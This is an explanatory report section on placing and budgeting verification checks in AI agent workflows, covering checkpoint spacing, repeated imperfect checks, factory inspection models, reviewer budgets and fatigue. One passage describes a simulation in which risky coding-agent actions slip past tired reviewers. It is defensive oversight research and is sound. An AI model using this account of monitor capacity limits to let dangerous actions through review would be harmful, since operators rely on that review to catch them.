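For requirements that nobody can formalise, *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) compares two remedies in a simulation with a correlation of 0.7. Combining several verifiers greatly reduced the errors that escaped, but required several calls per answer. Random audits by a perfect checker used far fewer resources but had little effect, because an audit can only catch errors in the answers it examines.

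## Place checks along a chain of dependent steps

In a chain, each step builds on the one before, so a single undetected error can ruin the whole run. The total loss is then no longer the sum of the losses from each step, so the value of a check depends on what happens at every other step, even if steps go wrong independently. Because the steps are in order, a team can also check several at once and go back if something is wrong.

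### When one error ruins the run

Suppose that a run succeeds only if no error escapes. An unchecked step is right with probability 0.98. A checked step lets an error through with probability 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, so it ends up right with probability 0.996. Ignoring false alarms, a run with m checked steps succeeds with probability

0.98^(50 − m) × 0.996^m.

The chance of success rises from 0.364 with no checks to 0.818 with every step checked. Each check multiplies it by 0.996/0.98, or about 1.016, so a check adds more when the chance is already high. The first check adds 0.0059 and the fiftieth adds 0.0131, about 2.2 times as much.

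The table is based on an assumed loss of 200 for a ruined run and an average loss of 1.325 per check, including repairs and false alarms.

| Steps checked | Chance of success | Loss from failed runs | Checks, repairs and false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4% | 127.2 | 0 | 127.2 |
| 1 | 37.0% | 126.0 | 1.3 | 127.3 |
| 25 | 54.6% | 90.8 | 33.1 | 123.9 |
| 50 | 81.8% | 36.3 | 66.3 | 102.6 |

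The first 25 checks save 3.2 and the next 25 save 21.4. When steps are identical, the best policy is therefore still to check all of them or none, as under the all-or-none rule, but the value of a single check no longer shows which. If a ruined run loses between 146 and 223, checking every step is best even though the first check isn't worth making on its own. A team that tried only a few checks in that range would see no net benefit and give up too early. If a ruined run loses less than 146, the best policy is to check nothing.

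Counting correct steps hides how often the whole chain fails. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each right 99% of the time. On average 99 steps are right, but all 100 are right only 37% of the time. Emadi also scored 50 chains of reasoning that a language model wrote for grade-school math problems. Of these, 16% earned at least four fifths of the available credit for correct steps but reached a wrong answer.

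### One check for several steps

So far each check has examined one step. In a chain, a check can instead examine the state of the work after several steps, as a coding agent does when it runs a project's tests after a series of edits. If the check fails, the agent goes back to the last state that passed, called a checkpoint, and repeats the steps since then. Longer segments need fewer checks but waste more work when something goes wrong. (This differs from the periodic checking that Zou and colleagues tried, where the verifier compared candidates for every fifth action and left the four in between alone.)

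*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* derives the best segment length, k, assuming that steps go wrong independently with probability p and that the check is perfect. A check costs c times as much as running one step, however long the segment is.

One attempt at a segment costs k + c. It passes only if all k steps are right, which has probability (1 − p)^k, so the agent needs 1/(1 − p)^k attempts on average. A run has n/k segments, and its expected cost is

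T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − p)^(−k).

| Steps per segment (k) | Segments | Average attempts per segment | Expected cost, T(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.02 | 102 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.11 | 66 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.22 | 67 |
| 50 | 1 | 2.75 | 140 |

Unlike the earlier tables, these totals include 50 for running every step once. Checking every step adds 52, nearly all for the checks, while checking only at the end adds 90, nearly all for repeated work.

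To find the best k, take the logarithm of T(k) and set its derivative to zero. Writing β for −ln(1 − p), this gives k² + ck = c/β, and so

k* = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c) ≈ 6.6.

When errors are rare and checks take little work, the best spacing between checks, k*, is close to √(c/p), which is 7.1 here. Per step of the run, checking adds c/k of work and repeating steps adds about k·p, and the total is smallest when these are equal. Because of the square root, the error rate has to fall to a quarter before checks can be twice as far apart.

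The exact interval has little effect on cost. Eight segments of six or seven steps cost 65.8, less than 2 below the cost of five segments of ten. The length of the run doesn't affect k*, but it greatly affects the cost of checking only at the end. For a run of 100 steps, checking every five steps costs 133, compared with 762 for checking once at the end.

Operators of large computers use a similar formula, the Young–Daly rule, to decide how often a long calculation should save its state. Their interval, √(2c/p), is √2 times as long as the interval between checks on an agent. It is longer because a crash stops the calculation at once and loses half a segment on average, while an agent's error goes undetected until the next check and the whole segment is lost.

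#### What the check costs as the segment grows

The law depends on a check that costs the same for ten steps as for one. Running a test suite is roughly like that. A reviewer who has to read every step is not. If the check costs v per step, a segment of k steps costs k(1 + v) per attempt, and the cost of the run is

n(1 + v)(1 − p)^(−k).

The cost of the run grows with k, the number of steps between checks, so it is best to check after every step. Waiting longer doesn't reduce the total cost of checking, and it puts more work at risk. At v = 1, the run costs 102 with a check after every step and 122 with one after every ten.

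Many checks take a fixed effort to understand the task and a further effort for each step read. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* shows that the square-root law still holds for these checks if c is replaced by the fixed effort divided by one plus the effort per step. If both are 0.5, c becomes 0.33 and the best interval falls from between six and seven steps to about four.

When a check covers a segment at a fixed cost, the saving can be large, even with the running example's imperfect check. Suppose the check passes 20% of wrong segments and rejects 5% of correct ones. With k = 5, checks and repeated steps add 18.3 to the cost of a run. About 2.2% of accepted segments are wrong, and if each one causes a loss of 100, undetected errors add another 21.9. The total of about 40 is well below the 56.1 for selective checking with the screen.

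#### When going back doesn't help

An agent can go back only if the steps can be undone. It can restore a file but can't recall an email, so a check has to come before any step that can't be undone, even if the formula would put the check elsewhere.

The law also assumes that the agent has a fresh chance of success at each attempt. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* weakens this assumption. If the chance of an error at each step, given that the segment is right so far, always lies between 1% and 4%, the cost lies between 63 and 74 with k = 5 and between 61 and 83 with k = 10, even if errors are dependent. Shorter segments are therefore safer when the error rate is uncertain. But the 1% and 4% limits must also hold after every failed attempt. An agent that has misread its instructions may make the same mistake each time it retries, which no formula with a fixed error rate describes. A team can limit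 the damage by capping the number of attempts and then handing the segment to a person or another model.

### Repeating an imperfect check

Most checks make mistakes, and a team may want to repeat them before it lets the chain continue. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* gives an exact law for an agent that redoes a step until t checks in a row accept it. In the present notation, the probabilities that one attempt is right and accepted, or wrong and accepted, are

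A = (1 − p)(1 − f)^t and B = p(1 − s)^t.

An accepted step is wrong with probability q = B/(A + B), and the agent needs 1/(A + B) attempts per step on average. The run fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n and takes an average of n(1 + t·c)/(A + B) units of work, where each attempt at a step again counts as 1 unit.

| Checks per attempt (t) | Accepted steps that are wrong | Runs that fail | Cost per run |
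|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 63.6% | 50 |
| 1 | 0.43% | 19.3% | 107 |
| 2 | 0.09% | 4.4% | 169 |
| 3 | 0.02% | 0.9% | 238 |

Each further check divides the odds of an error by (1 − f)/(1 − s), which is 4.75 here. A check helps only if this ratio is above 1, meaning that it accepts correct steps more often than wrong ones. Repeating checks also raises the chance of a false alarm. A correct step passes all three checks only 86% of the time, and when it fails one, the agent has to redo it. For very long runs with strict targets, these needless repeats make the total number of steps grow faster than the length of the run.

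The law treats repeated checks of one attempt as independent, given whether the step is right. If the checker can't detect 10% of errors, as in an earlier example, two checks miss 11.1% of errors instead of 4%, and 11.8% of runs fail instead of 4.4%. The paper covers this case by replacing the powers of s and f with averages over individual steps. Its measurements suggest this correction is needed, because the verifier treated naturally occurring wrong answers differently from answers the researchers had corrupted on purpose.

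Combining local checks with checkpoints can work better than using either alone. One example in the paper has 1,020 steps, an error rate of 5%, a local check that costs 0.2 and misses 1% of errors, and a checkpoint that costs 2 and catches every error in its segment. Checkpoints alone work best about every five steps and cost 1.81 per step. Local checks alone cost 1.63 per step, because each attempt needs two to keep failures below 5%. One local check per attempt with a checkpoint every 51 steps costs 1.41 per step, and no error survives. The local checks remove most errors early, so the more expensive checkpoints can be far apart.

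### A trial with GPT-6 Astra

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* also tests its checkpoint law on OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra. Each task was a chain of 16 calculations. At each step, the model multiplied the current number by a constant, added another constant and kept the last 16 digits, so an early mistake carried through to the answer. On a separate set of chains, the researchers measured an error rate of 4.9% per step and found that a yes-or-no check used 87.4% as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as a step.

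A rule fixed in advance used these figures to select the lowest-cost policy that would keep failures below 10%. The options included no checking, repeated sampling, step-by-step checks, checkpoints, and checks combined with checkpoints. The rule selected a checkpoint every four steps, with a forecast cost of 25.2. On 100 new chains, that policy failed once and had an average cost of 25.2 (95% interval 24.1 to 26.4), the lowest of the policies that met the target. Without checks, 51 of 100 chains succeeded, compared with a forecast of 44.8%.

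When the price of a perfect check was 1, 4 and 16, the checking intervals with the lowest forecast cost were 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively. The same intervals had the lowest measured cost. The agreement at a price of 16 is weak evidence for the formula, because its forecast costs for intervals of 8 and 16 steps differ by no more than 0.3.

Voting at each step took far more model calls. With 15 answers per step, the most common answer was right at all 96 steps of six chains, but each chain needed 240 calls. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* proves that, in the worst case, an agent that can only sample answers, without any signal of whether they are right, needs more samples per step as the chain gets longer, but a perfect check removes this growth.

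The trial is good evidence that the arithmetic works when its inputs are known. It is weaker evidence for ordinary agents, because the segment check relied on a program that combined four calculations into a single formula, a shortcut few tasks offer. The trial also didn't count the work of combining them. The error rate varied sharply with the number the model was working on, contrary to the law's assumption, but the cost forecast was still accurate.

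Another experiment in the paper tested whether a chain needs separate steps at all. GPT-6 Astra worked through 70 chains of 16 math problems, in which each problem used the previous answer. Given a whole chain in one call, it got every problem right in 64 chains. Working one problem at a time, with a verifier and prompts that contained only what the next problem needed, it got all 70 chains right but read 2.5 times as much text. Working one problem at a time without a verifier, and with the full history in every prompt, it got 65 right. Splitting up the work therefore doesn't seem to help much by itself.

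### Inspection along a production line

The checkpoint law gives one interval for the whole run because every step in its model has the same error rate and every check uses the same resources. These conditions rarely hold in factories, where products pass through different operations in a fixed order and engineers have to choose which operations to follow with an inspection.

In *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, Lindsay and Bishop (1964) modelled the choice of where to inspect and what share of items to inspect at each place. They proved that the total cost of inspection and scrap is lowest at an extreme point, a corner of the range of possible programs, so a planner can ignore most of the other programs. *Optimal inspection effort and scheduling for a manufacturing process with repair* (1995) describes "all or none" inspection as a common result of such models, and criticises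 them for ignoring the extra load that inspection and repair put on the line.

Even if the only choice at each place is to inspect everything or nothing, 50 places allow more than 10^15 inspection programs. Lindsay and Bishop searched them with dynamic programming, which starts from the last decision and works backwards. This works because earlier steps affect later decisions only through the number of defects still in the product.

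#### Three stages by hand

Suppose an agent plans a change, writes the code and prepares the release. These stages introduce 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 errors on average, or one per run, as before. After each stage, the team can check all the work so far at a cost of 10. The check catches 80% of the errors present, whichever stage they came from, and raises no false alarms. Repairing an error costs 5 after planning, 10 after coding and 40 after the release is ready, because more work has to be redone. Each error that is never caught costs 100.

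Begin with the last check, when x errors are present on average. Skipping it costs 100x. Making it costs

10 + 0.8x × 40 + 0.2x × 100 = 10 + 52x,

so the check is worthwhile if x is above 0.21.

The preceding decision is whether to check at the end of coding. If nobody checked the plan, 0.8 errors are present at that point. Without a check, 1.0 error reaches the last stage, where the best choice is to check, at a cost of 62. With a check, the team pays 10 for the check and 6.4 for repairs, and 0.16 errors remain. Then 0.36 errors reach the last stage, where checking costs 28.7. The total is 45.1, which is less than 62, so the team should check at the end of coding.

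If somebody checked the plan, 0.64 errors are present after coding. The same calculation gives 53.7 without a check at this point and 42.2 with one, so the team should check in this case too.

The remaining decision is whether to check the plan, which is the first stage. Skipping this check gives the total of 45.1. Making it gives 53.0, which is the sum of 10 for the check, 0.8 for repairs and 42.2 for the stages that follow. The best policy is therefore to skip the first check and make the other two. Three stages allow only eight policies, and comparing all of them confirms the result.

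| Checks made after | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| No stage | 100 |
| Planning | 94.8 |
| Coding | 52.4 |
| Release | 62.0 |
| Planning and coding | 58.7 |
| Planning and release | 64.5 |
| Coding and release | 45.1 |
| All three | 53.0 |

Checking the plan saves 5.2 if it is the only check, but loses 7.9 if the other two are in place, because those checks catch most of the same errors. These checks are substitutes, but when a single error ruins the run, checks on different steps are complements. A real chain can have both substitutes and complements, so a team has to compare whole policies instead of judging each check alone.

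#### Shortest routes and fallible inspectors

*Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* (White, 1969) treats the choice of where to inspect along a production line as a search for the shortest route through a network. One model allows unlimited inspection and the other a limited amount. In both, inspectors check either the whole batch or none of it at each stage, and defects occur independently at known rates.

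The same idea works for checkpoints. The chain can be drawn with a point before the first step and after every step, and an arrow from each point to every later one. Each arrow stands for a segment, and its length is that segment's expected cost. The shortest route from start to finish stops at the best places to check. Error rates can differ between steps. With a check that costs 1, segments should be about four steps long where 5% of steps are wrong, and nine or ten where 1% are. If the team can make only five checks, it looks for the shortest route with at most five arrows.

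These early models left out the inspectors' own mistakes. Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding (2006), in *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies in discrete-part manufacturing*, classified 58 papers on inspection strategy, and more than half assumed error-free inspection. Ballou and Pazer (1982), in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, studied inspectors with constant, known error rates and inspectors whose performance varied at random. The level of the constant rates had a large effect, under certain conditions, on how many inspection stations a line should have and where they should go, but random variation had little effect.

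In the running example, the value of a check, V, changes linearly with the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, so only their averages matter if their variation is unrelated to which steps are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors on some days and 90% on others, averaging 80%, is then worth the same as one who always catches 80%. This no longer holds if the reviewer's bad days coincide with the difficult runs.

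### Hewlett-Packard's circuit boards

Chevalier and Wein (1997), in *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, applied such a model at a Hewlett-Packard plant, apparently the first application in this field to a working factory. The plant made about 50 types of board and put every board through three tests: an in-circuit test that measured each component separately, a functional test that ran the board on simulated inputs, and a system test of the finished product. Later tests could detect subtler defects, but tracing a fault took more work. Inspection accounted for about half of the manufacturing cost, and the managers vaguely suspected that they were testing too much.

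Solving the model gives the choice of tests, and the strictness of each, that minimizes the total cost of testing, repairs and defects that reach customers. The model extends the three-stage calculation from one type of defect to six. In both, only the expected number of defects matters, because every cost is proportional to it.

Its rule for strictness extends the thresholds described earlier. A test should reject a component when the probability that it is bad exceeds

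(cost of a repair now) / (cost of letting one more defect through to the next stage).

The second cost depends on what comes later, so a good later check allows an earlier one to be more lenient. In the three-stage example, an error that gets past coding costs 52 with the final check in place and 100 without it. The coding check should therefore reject anything with more than a 19% chance of being wrong if the final check is in place, and anything with more than a 10% chance if it isn't.

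#### The missing data

Chevalier and Wein couldn't calculate the best policy for the plant. The number of defects that reach a test depends on the tests before it, and the plant had always used every test, so they couldn't tell from its records how many defects would reach the functional test if boards skipped the in-circuit test.

They also couldn't measure the tests' noise precisely enough. At their request, the plant measured 79 components on each of ten boards, ten times on each of three machines, for almost 24,000 readings. The variance estimates could still be off by about 50% in either direction. Small errors mattered, because the probability that a component was good fell steeply near the limits of the acceptable range. If the noise was overestimated by 11%, a limit meant to be set where a component had a 90% chance of being good could end up where the chance was only 20–40%.

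They settled for simpler rules. Each test would accept any component that was more likely than not to be good. To choose which tests to use, they assumed that skipping a test would not change the false alarms in later tests, but would increase the defects those tests missed in proportion to the number of defects reaching them. They then compared all eight combinations of tests for three representative types of board.

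| Board type | Tests in use | Tests proposed | Predicted saving in inspection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | In-circuit and system | 20% |
| 2 | All three | Functional only | 23% |
| 3 | All three | Functional and system | 6.5% |

No single policy suited every board. The plant's managers were inclined to do more in-circuit tests and drop functional ones, but the best policy under the model was to drop the in-circuit test for two of the three board types. About 55% of the components the in-circuit test rejected were good. For the four inductors in the experiment, the noise was larger than the real differences between parts, so testing them was pointless. On one type of board, the new limits cut the cost of the test by about 5%.

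The plant used the model for about two years, until changes in its products made the model obsolete. During that time it dropped the in-circuit test for several new boards. Its engineers believed they had saved a significant amount, but they couldn't separate the model's effect from that of other changes. The savings in the table are therefore unconfirmed predictions. Chevalier and Wein thought their biggest contribution might have been the measurements, because the plant had never studied its tests' errors thoroughly.

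A team that has always checked every step of an agent's work also has no record of what its final tests would catch if it dropped an earlier review. It can find out more easily than a factory can, by skipping that review on some runs in an environment where mistakes do no harm.

### Spacing checks to trace failures

Checks can also help a team find which step tends to cause failures and improve the agent. Emadi studies where to put checks for this purpose. The results concern learning from many runs, not catching errors during one, so they don't replace the checkpoint law.

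Suppose that a team sees only whether each run succeeded. A mistake at an early step changes what follows, but later steps blur the difference, because good and bad starting points can lead to similar states. In Emadi's model, each later step leaves at most a fraction η of the evidence. The number of runs needed to tell whether a given step is at fault therefore grows exponentially with its distance from the outcome. With N runs and an initial signal of strength Δ², the greatest distance at which the team can still tell is about

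ln(N·Δ²) / ln(1/η).

With 10,000 runs and Δ² = 0.2, this distance is 47 steps if η is 0.85. In a 50-step process, the first few steps are then too far from the final outcome, so the team needs at least one check along the way. If η is 0.9, the distance is 72 steps, and the final outcome can be enough.

Evidence about a step weakens with each later step until there is a check, so the hardest step to judge is the first one in the longest gap without a check. If every step weakens the evidence equally, even spacing gives the lowest worst-case error because it makes the longest gap as short as possible. For example, four evenly spaced checks divide 50 steps into gaps of ten. In a simulation with 20 steps and three checks, even spacing had a worst-case error 40–47% lower than schedules with checks bunched early, bunched late or placed at random.

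If some steps blur the evidence more than others, the checks should be unevenly spaced. Emadi proves that a simple procedure then uses the fewest checks. It works forward from the start of the chain and places each check as late as possible without losing too much evidence since the last one. The loss between two checks is the sum of ln(1/η) over the steps between them, and it must stay below about ln(N·Δ²).

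Suppose that η is 0.7 for the first 20 steps of a run and 0.9 for the other 30. With 1,100 runs and Δ² = 0.2, the limit on the loss is 5.4. Each early step adds 0.357 to the loss, which reaches 5.35 after step 15, so the check belongs there. The loss over the remaining 35 steps is only 4.9, so one check is enough. A check at the midpoint, after step 25, would come after a loss of 7.7, which is too much for the team to judge the first steps reliably.

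A schedule for tracing failures may therefore differ from one for preventing them. The checkpoint law places checks closer together where errors are frequent, but checks for tracing should be closer together where later work hides errors, even if errors there are rare. Checks for tracing also don't have to interrupt the agent, because a team can run them on stored copies of the work after the run ends.

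## Adjust the policy when reviewers are scarce

Most of the policies so far let a team buy as many checks as it wants at a price of 1 each. That is realistic for a test suite, but a person can examine only so many steps in a day. If the worthwhile checks would take more time than the reviewers have, the team has to skip some. Each extra check may also delay other work or tire the reviewer, so a check that looks worthwhile on its own can still do net harm.

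### A budget works like a higher price

Suppose reviewers can make an average of five checks per run. In the five-band example, 5.6 steps per run are worth checking, which is slightly too many. The team can add a charge, θ, to the price of every check and raise it until demand falls to five. A step with error probability q then gets a check only if

q·s·(L − r) − (1 − q)·f·a − c > θ.

The left side is V, the net value of one check, with the step's own error probability in place of the average.

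| Band | Steps per run | Net value of a check | Checks with a budget of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.4 | 20.9 | 1.4 |
| High | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Middle | 10.0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Low | 14.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Bottom | 19.7 | −1.1 | 0 |

The right charge is 4.17, the value of a check in the high band. Any lower charge leaves demand for checks at 5.6, and any higher charge cuts it to 1.4. At 4.17, the team has no reason to prefer one high-band step over another, so it checks as many as the budget allows. A run then costs 58.6, compared with 56.1 without the budget limit.

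θ is a shadow price, which means it measures what the team loses by having one check too few. Nobody pays it. Here the team should be willing to pay up to 5.17 for an extra check, which is the usual price plus θ. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves the same equivalence for language models that may refuse to answer questions. A limit on the total number of unnecessary refusals leads to the same decisions as a fixed penalty for each one. The penalty is the same for every question because each unnecessary refusal counts equally toward the limit.

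A tight budget makes a screen more valuable. If all 50 steps look alike, five checks save only 5 × 0.275, or about 1.4 per run, leaving a cost of 98.6. The screen therefore saves 40 per run under the budget, compared with 30 when the team can check every step.

Applying the budget across many runs is better than allowing exactly five checks in each. With independent errors, the screen flags more than five steps in 49% of runs and fewer than five in 33%. A cap on each run would prevent useful checks in the first group and leave reviewers idle in the second, raising the average cost to about 61.1. A fixed θ also lets the agent decide whether to have each step checked without knowing how many risky steps will follow.

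If some checks take longer than others, θ applies to each minute of checking, and the natural ranking is by value per minute. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, point out that this ranking is only approximately right when checks can't be split. Suppose ten minutes remain. One check takes six minutes and saves 30, while two others take five minutes each and save 22 each. The six-minute check has the highest value per minute, but it leaves too little time for either of the others, which together save 44.

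### When checking makes other work wait

Many teams have no fixed budget for checks, but every minute a reviewer spends on a check delays their other work. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that reviews AI-written drafts, with θ equal to the cost of this delay per unit of reviewer time.

The reviewer in their model also chooses how long to spend on each draft. After a review of length t, the chance that an error remains is q·e^(−κt), where κ measures how effective reviewing is. The reviewer minimises

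θ·t + L·q·e^(−κt).

It is worth continuing as long as the next moment of review prevents more loss than it costs, that is, while κ·L·q·e^(−κt) is greater than θ. A draft therefore gets no review if its error probability is below θ/(κL). Above that threshold, the best length is

t = (1/κ)·ln(κ·L·q/θ).

In the running example, one unit of time is the length of a standard check, and we set κ ≈ 1.61 so that one unit catches 80% of errors. The table excludes repairs and false alarms.

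| Band | Error probability | Review time at θ = 1 | Review time at θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 29% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| High | 7.1% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 1.5% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Low | 0.68% | 0.05 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0.25% | 0 | 0 |

Review time grows with the logarithm of risk, so a step gets one more unit of time for each fivefold increase in its risk. Each review stops when the remaining risk reaches a threshold, which is 0.6% when the charge θ is 1 and 3.1% when it is 5. If the reviewer has five units of time per run, a charge of about 3.8 uses all of them. An average of 0.43 errors per run then escape, compared with 0.47 if the reviewer spends the same time on five standard checks.

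The remaining question is how large θ is. With tasks arriving at random at an average rate λ, and a team that is busy for a share ρ of its time, Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard queueing formula for the average wait, W:

W = λ·m₂ / (2(1 − ρ)),

where m₂ is the average of the squared time per task. If each unit of waiting costs w, their charge for reviewer time works out as

θ = w·λ²·W / (1 − ρ).

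The spare capacity, 1 − ρ, appears twice in the formula for θ, because W also contains it. Other things equal, θ becomes 25 times as high when a team goes from 50% to 90% busy.

The charge and the amount of reviewing determine each other, so the two have to be consistent. In one example, risky drafts become more common while the number of drafts stays the same. The consistent value of θ rises from 0.43 to 1.32, and the threshold for review rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. A draft with a 20% chance of error would get a review before the change but not after it. Each decision is sensible given the queue, but the team ends up tolerating a higher chance of error in unreviewed drafts when risky drafts are more common.

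Skipping reviews also saves less time than it seems, because undetected errors come back to the same team as rework. With the values in that example, the first moments of review save more time than they take whenever the chance of an error is above a third. For an agent, the team can also look for ways to lower w, such as letting a job wait until the morning if the delay does no harm. The team then has no reason to skip that job's review because the afternoon is busy.

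### When tired reviewers miss more

The catch rate may fall as the number of checks rises. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Most were chosen to be hard cases, including 54 ambiguous actions, such as installing a package, and 12 that look alarming but are harmless. Turan labeled 42 of the actions safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones that should be blocked.

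Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and every action above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action it was sent until it reached its capacity, a set number of reviews. Each review beyond that lowered the catch rate by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
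|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending fewer actions to the reviewer lets some dangerous ones through unreviewed, but sending more exhausts the reviewer. The best share to send is high because the risk scores were poor at separating safe actions from dangerous ones. Under a loss scale that treated the reviewer as perfect, the policy with the lowest loss was to send almost everything. The table also shows that adjusting the threshold helps less than increasing the reviewer's capacity. For a reviewer with a capacity of 10, the best threshold lowers the share of dangerous actions that get through from 69% to 56%, while raising the capacity to 50 lowers it to 39%, even if the reviewer sees every action.

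Turan states that this pattern follows from the assumed decline and is not a finding about real people. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh, so the true losses could be higher. All the results come from one small set of coding actions, which one person labeled in ways that are debatable. Three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately (a score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

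In the running example, suppose the catch rate is 85% minus one percentage point for every check in the run. It is then 80% with five checks, as before, but 35% with 50. The next table uses an escape cost of 1,000. At that cost, checking every step was best when the catch rate stayed at 80%.

| Bands checked | Checks per run | Errors caught in 100 | Cost if the catch rate stays at 80% | Cost if it falls |
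|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.4 | 33 | 686 | 671 |
| Top two | 5.6 | 56 | 452 | 456 |
| Top three | 15.6 | 59 | 345 | 434 |
| Top four | 30.4 | 52 | 284 | 524 |
| All | 50 | 35 | 266 | 714 |

*The errors caught are those with a falling catch rate.*

Checking all 50 steps catches hardly more errors than checking the riskiest one or two. Each added check tires reviewers, so they miss more errors in the other steps they check. When the team already reviews the top three risk bands, one more check lowers the catch rate there by one percentage point. Those bands contain 0.85 wrong steps on average, so the loss is 0.01 × 0.85 × 995, or about 8.5. A check in the low band gains only 3.4, so the team should leave that band unchecked.

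A reviewer's accuracy may not decline steadily. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses curves on which accuracy rises as the person warms up and then falls, in one case from 90% to 100% and then towards 70%. The paper trains a controller that takes the number of cases the person has already handled as an input. If the controller sends the person too many cases, the training raises a penalty on sending more, much as a team would raise θ. The controller did better than methods that assume constant accuracy, but only with simulated people whose accuracy followed such curves.

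### Concentrate the effort or spread it

A team with limited hours can review many steps briefly or a few thoroughly. Avenhaus and Kilgour studied this choice for arms-control inspectors in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013) explain in *Inspection and crime prevention* that the better choice depends on how the chance of detection grows with effort. The inspector should divide the effort among the sites if each extra hour raises that chance by less than the one before, but put all of it into one randomly chosen site if each extra hour raises it by more.

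In Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, each extra unit of time spent on a step catches fewer errors than the last. In the running example, spending one unit on each of two equally risky steps catches 80% of the errors in both, while spending both units on one step catches 96% of its errors and none of the other's. Returns can rise instead when a reviewer first has to understand unfamiliar code. If one hour on a step catches 20% of its errors and two hours catch 80%, spending both hours on the same step is better than dividing them.

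Many reviews probably have rising returns at first and falling returns later. Suppose a review catches 20% of errors if it lasts one hour, 80% if it lasts two, and 90% if it lasts three, and a reviewer has six hours for six steps that each have a 10% chance of being wrong. Reviewing all six steps for one hour each catches 0.12 errors on average, reviewing three for two hours each catches 0.24, and reviewing two for three hours each catches 0.18. The reviewer catches the most errors by doing as many reviews as possible of the length with the highest catch rate per hour.

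The random choice matters in arms control because a country that knew it would escape inspection could cheat. An agent's ordinary mistakes don't depend on the inspection plan, so a team can check the riskiest steps. Avenhaus and Kilgour also warn that deciding in advance how to distribute inspection effort can be very inefficient. The cap of five checks in every run was a small example of this.

### What to rank by

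When the review budget is limited, the order in which steps reach the reviewer matters more than the exact threshold. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, compared several orders using 500 chest X-rays and a model that estimated the chance of disease. Readings from five radiologists for five conditions gave 25 pairs of radiologist and condition. The paper's preferred score, decision value, is the expected gain from changing the decision after hearing from the radiologist. This is Howard's value of information before subtracting the price of the consultation.

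The table gives the average gain per image from reviewing 20% of the images, under three assumptions about which mistakes matter most.

| Images ranked by | Both mistakes equally serious | Missed disease five times as serious | False alarm five times as serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision value | 0.164 | 0.191 | 0.003 |
| Closeness to the decision threshold | 0.144 | 0.189 | 0.003 |
| Model's uncertainty | 0.144 | 0.149 | 0.000 |
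| Expected improvement in prediction | 0.092 | 0.129 | 0.000 |
| Random order | 0.076 | 0.109 | 0.001 |

When both mistakes are equally serious, the decision threshold is 50%, where the model is also most uncertain, so ranking images by uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by decision value. When missed disease is more serious, the threshold moves to 17%, and ranking by uncertainty sends the radiologist the wrong images. When false alarms are more serious, the threshold is 83%, and hardly any reading could change the decision. Even among the images where the radiologist and the model disagreed most, 97.4% had no decision value, so in that case a scarce radiologist is best used to review something else.

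Closeness to the threshold is a good substitute for decision value in two of the three cases, and a team can compute it without predicting what the reviewer will say. The comparison uses estimates of how each reading should change the decision and treats the majority vote of the other four radiologists as the truth, so it measures the potential benefit of reviews rather than a hospital's actual gains.

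Ranking an agent's steps by risk alone can go wrong in the same way. For the riskiest steps, those in the top band, rework without a check is cheaper than review. If the team can do that, those steps don't need a reviewer, so the 4.2 steps in the high band fit within the budget of five and θ falls to zero.

A review is also worth less if the reviewer can't fix the errors they find. Park and colleagues tested this with 720 answers, half of them wrong, and enough time to review 144. Ranking by the chance of an error put 142 wrong answers in the queue, and a ranking that also counted severity and ease of repair put in 144. But the evidence supplied a definite correction for only about 43 of the wrong answers in the first queue, compared with 102 in the second. The second ranking left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because they were usually harder to repair. It would therefore be a poor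 choice for an agent's steps if the reviewer can simply block a step without repairing it.

### Two tests that disagree

An agent should also be able to use value of information to decide when to interrupt its user with a question. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model list what the user might want, assign probabilities, and predict the answers to each possible question. The agent asks the best question if the expected gain in the final result exceeds the penalty for asking. The tasks were guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each task and penalty.

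The agent did worse when the penalty for each question was higher. In one series with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative at a penalty of 0.05 per question. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, whereas asking nothing would have scored 0. An agent that valued questions correctly would not lose on average by asking them, so this one probably overestimated their value, an error that does the most damage when attention is scarce.

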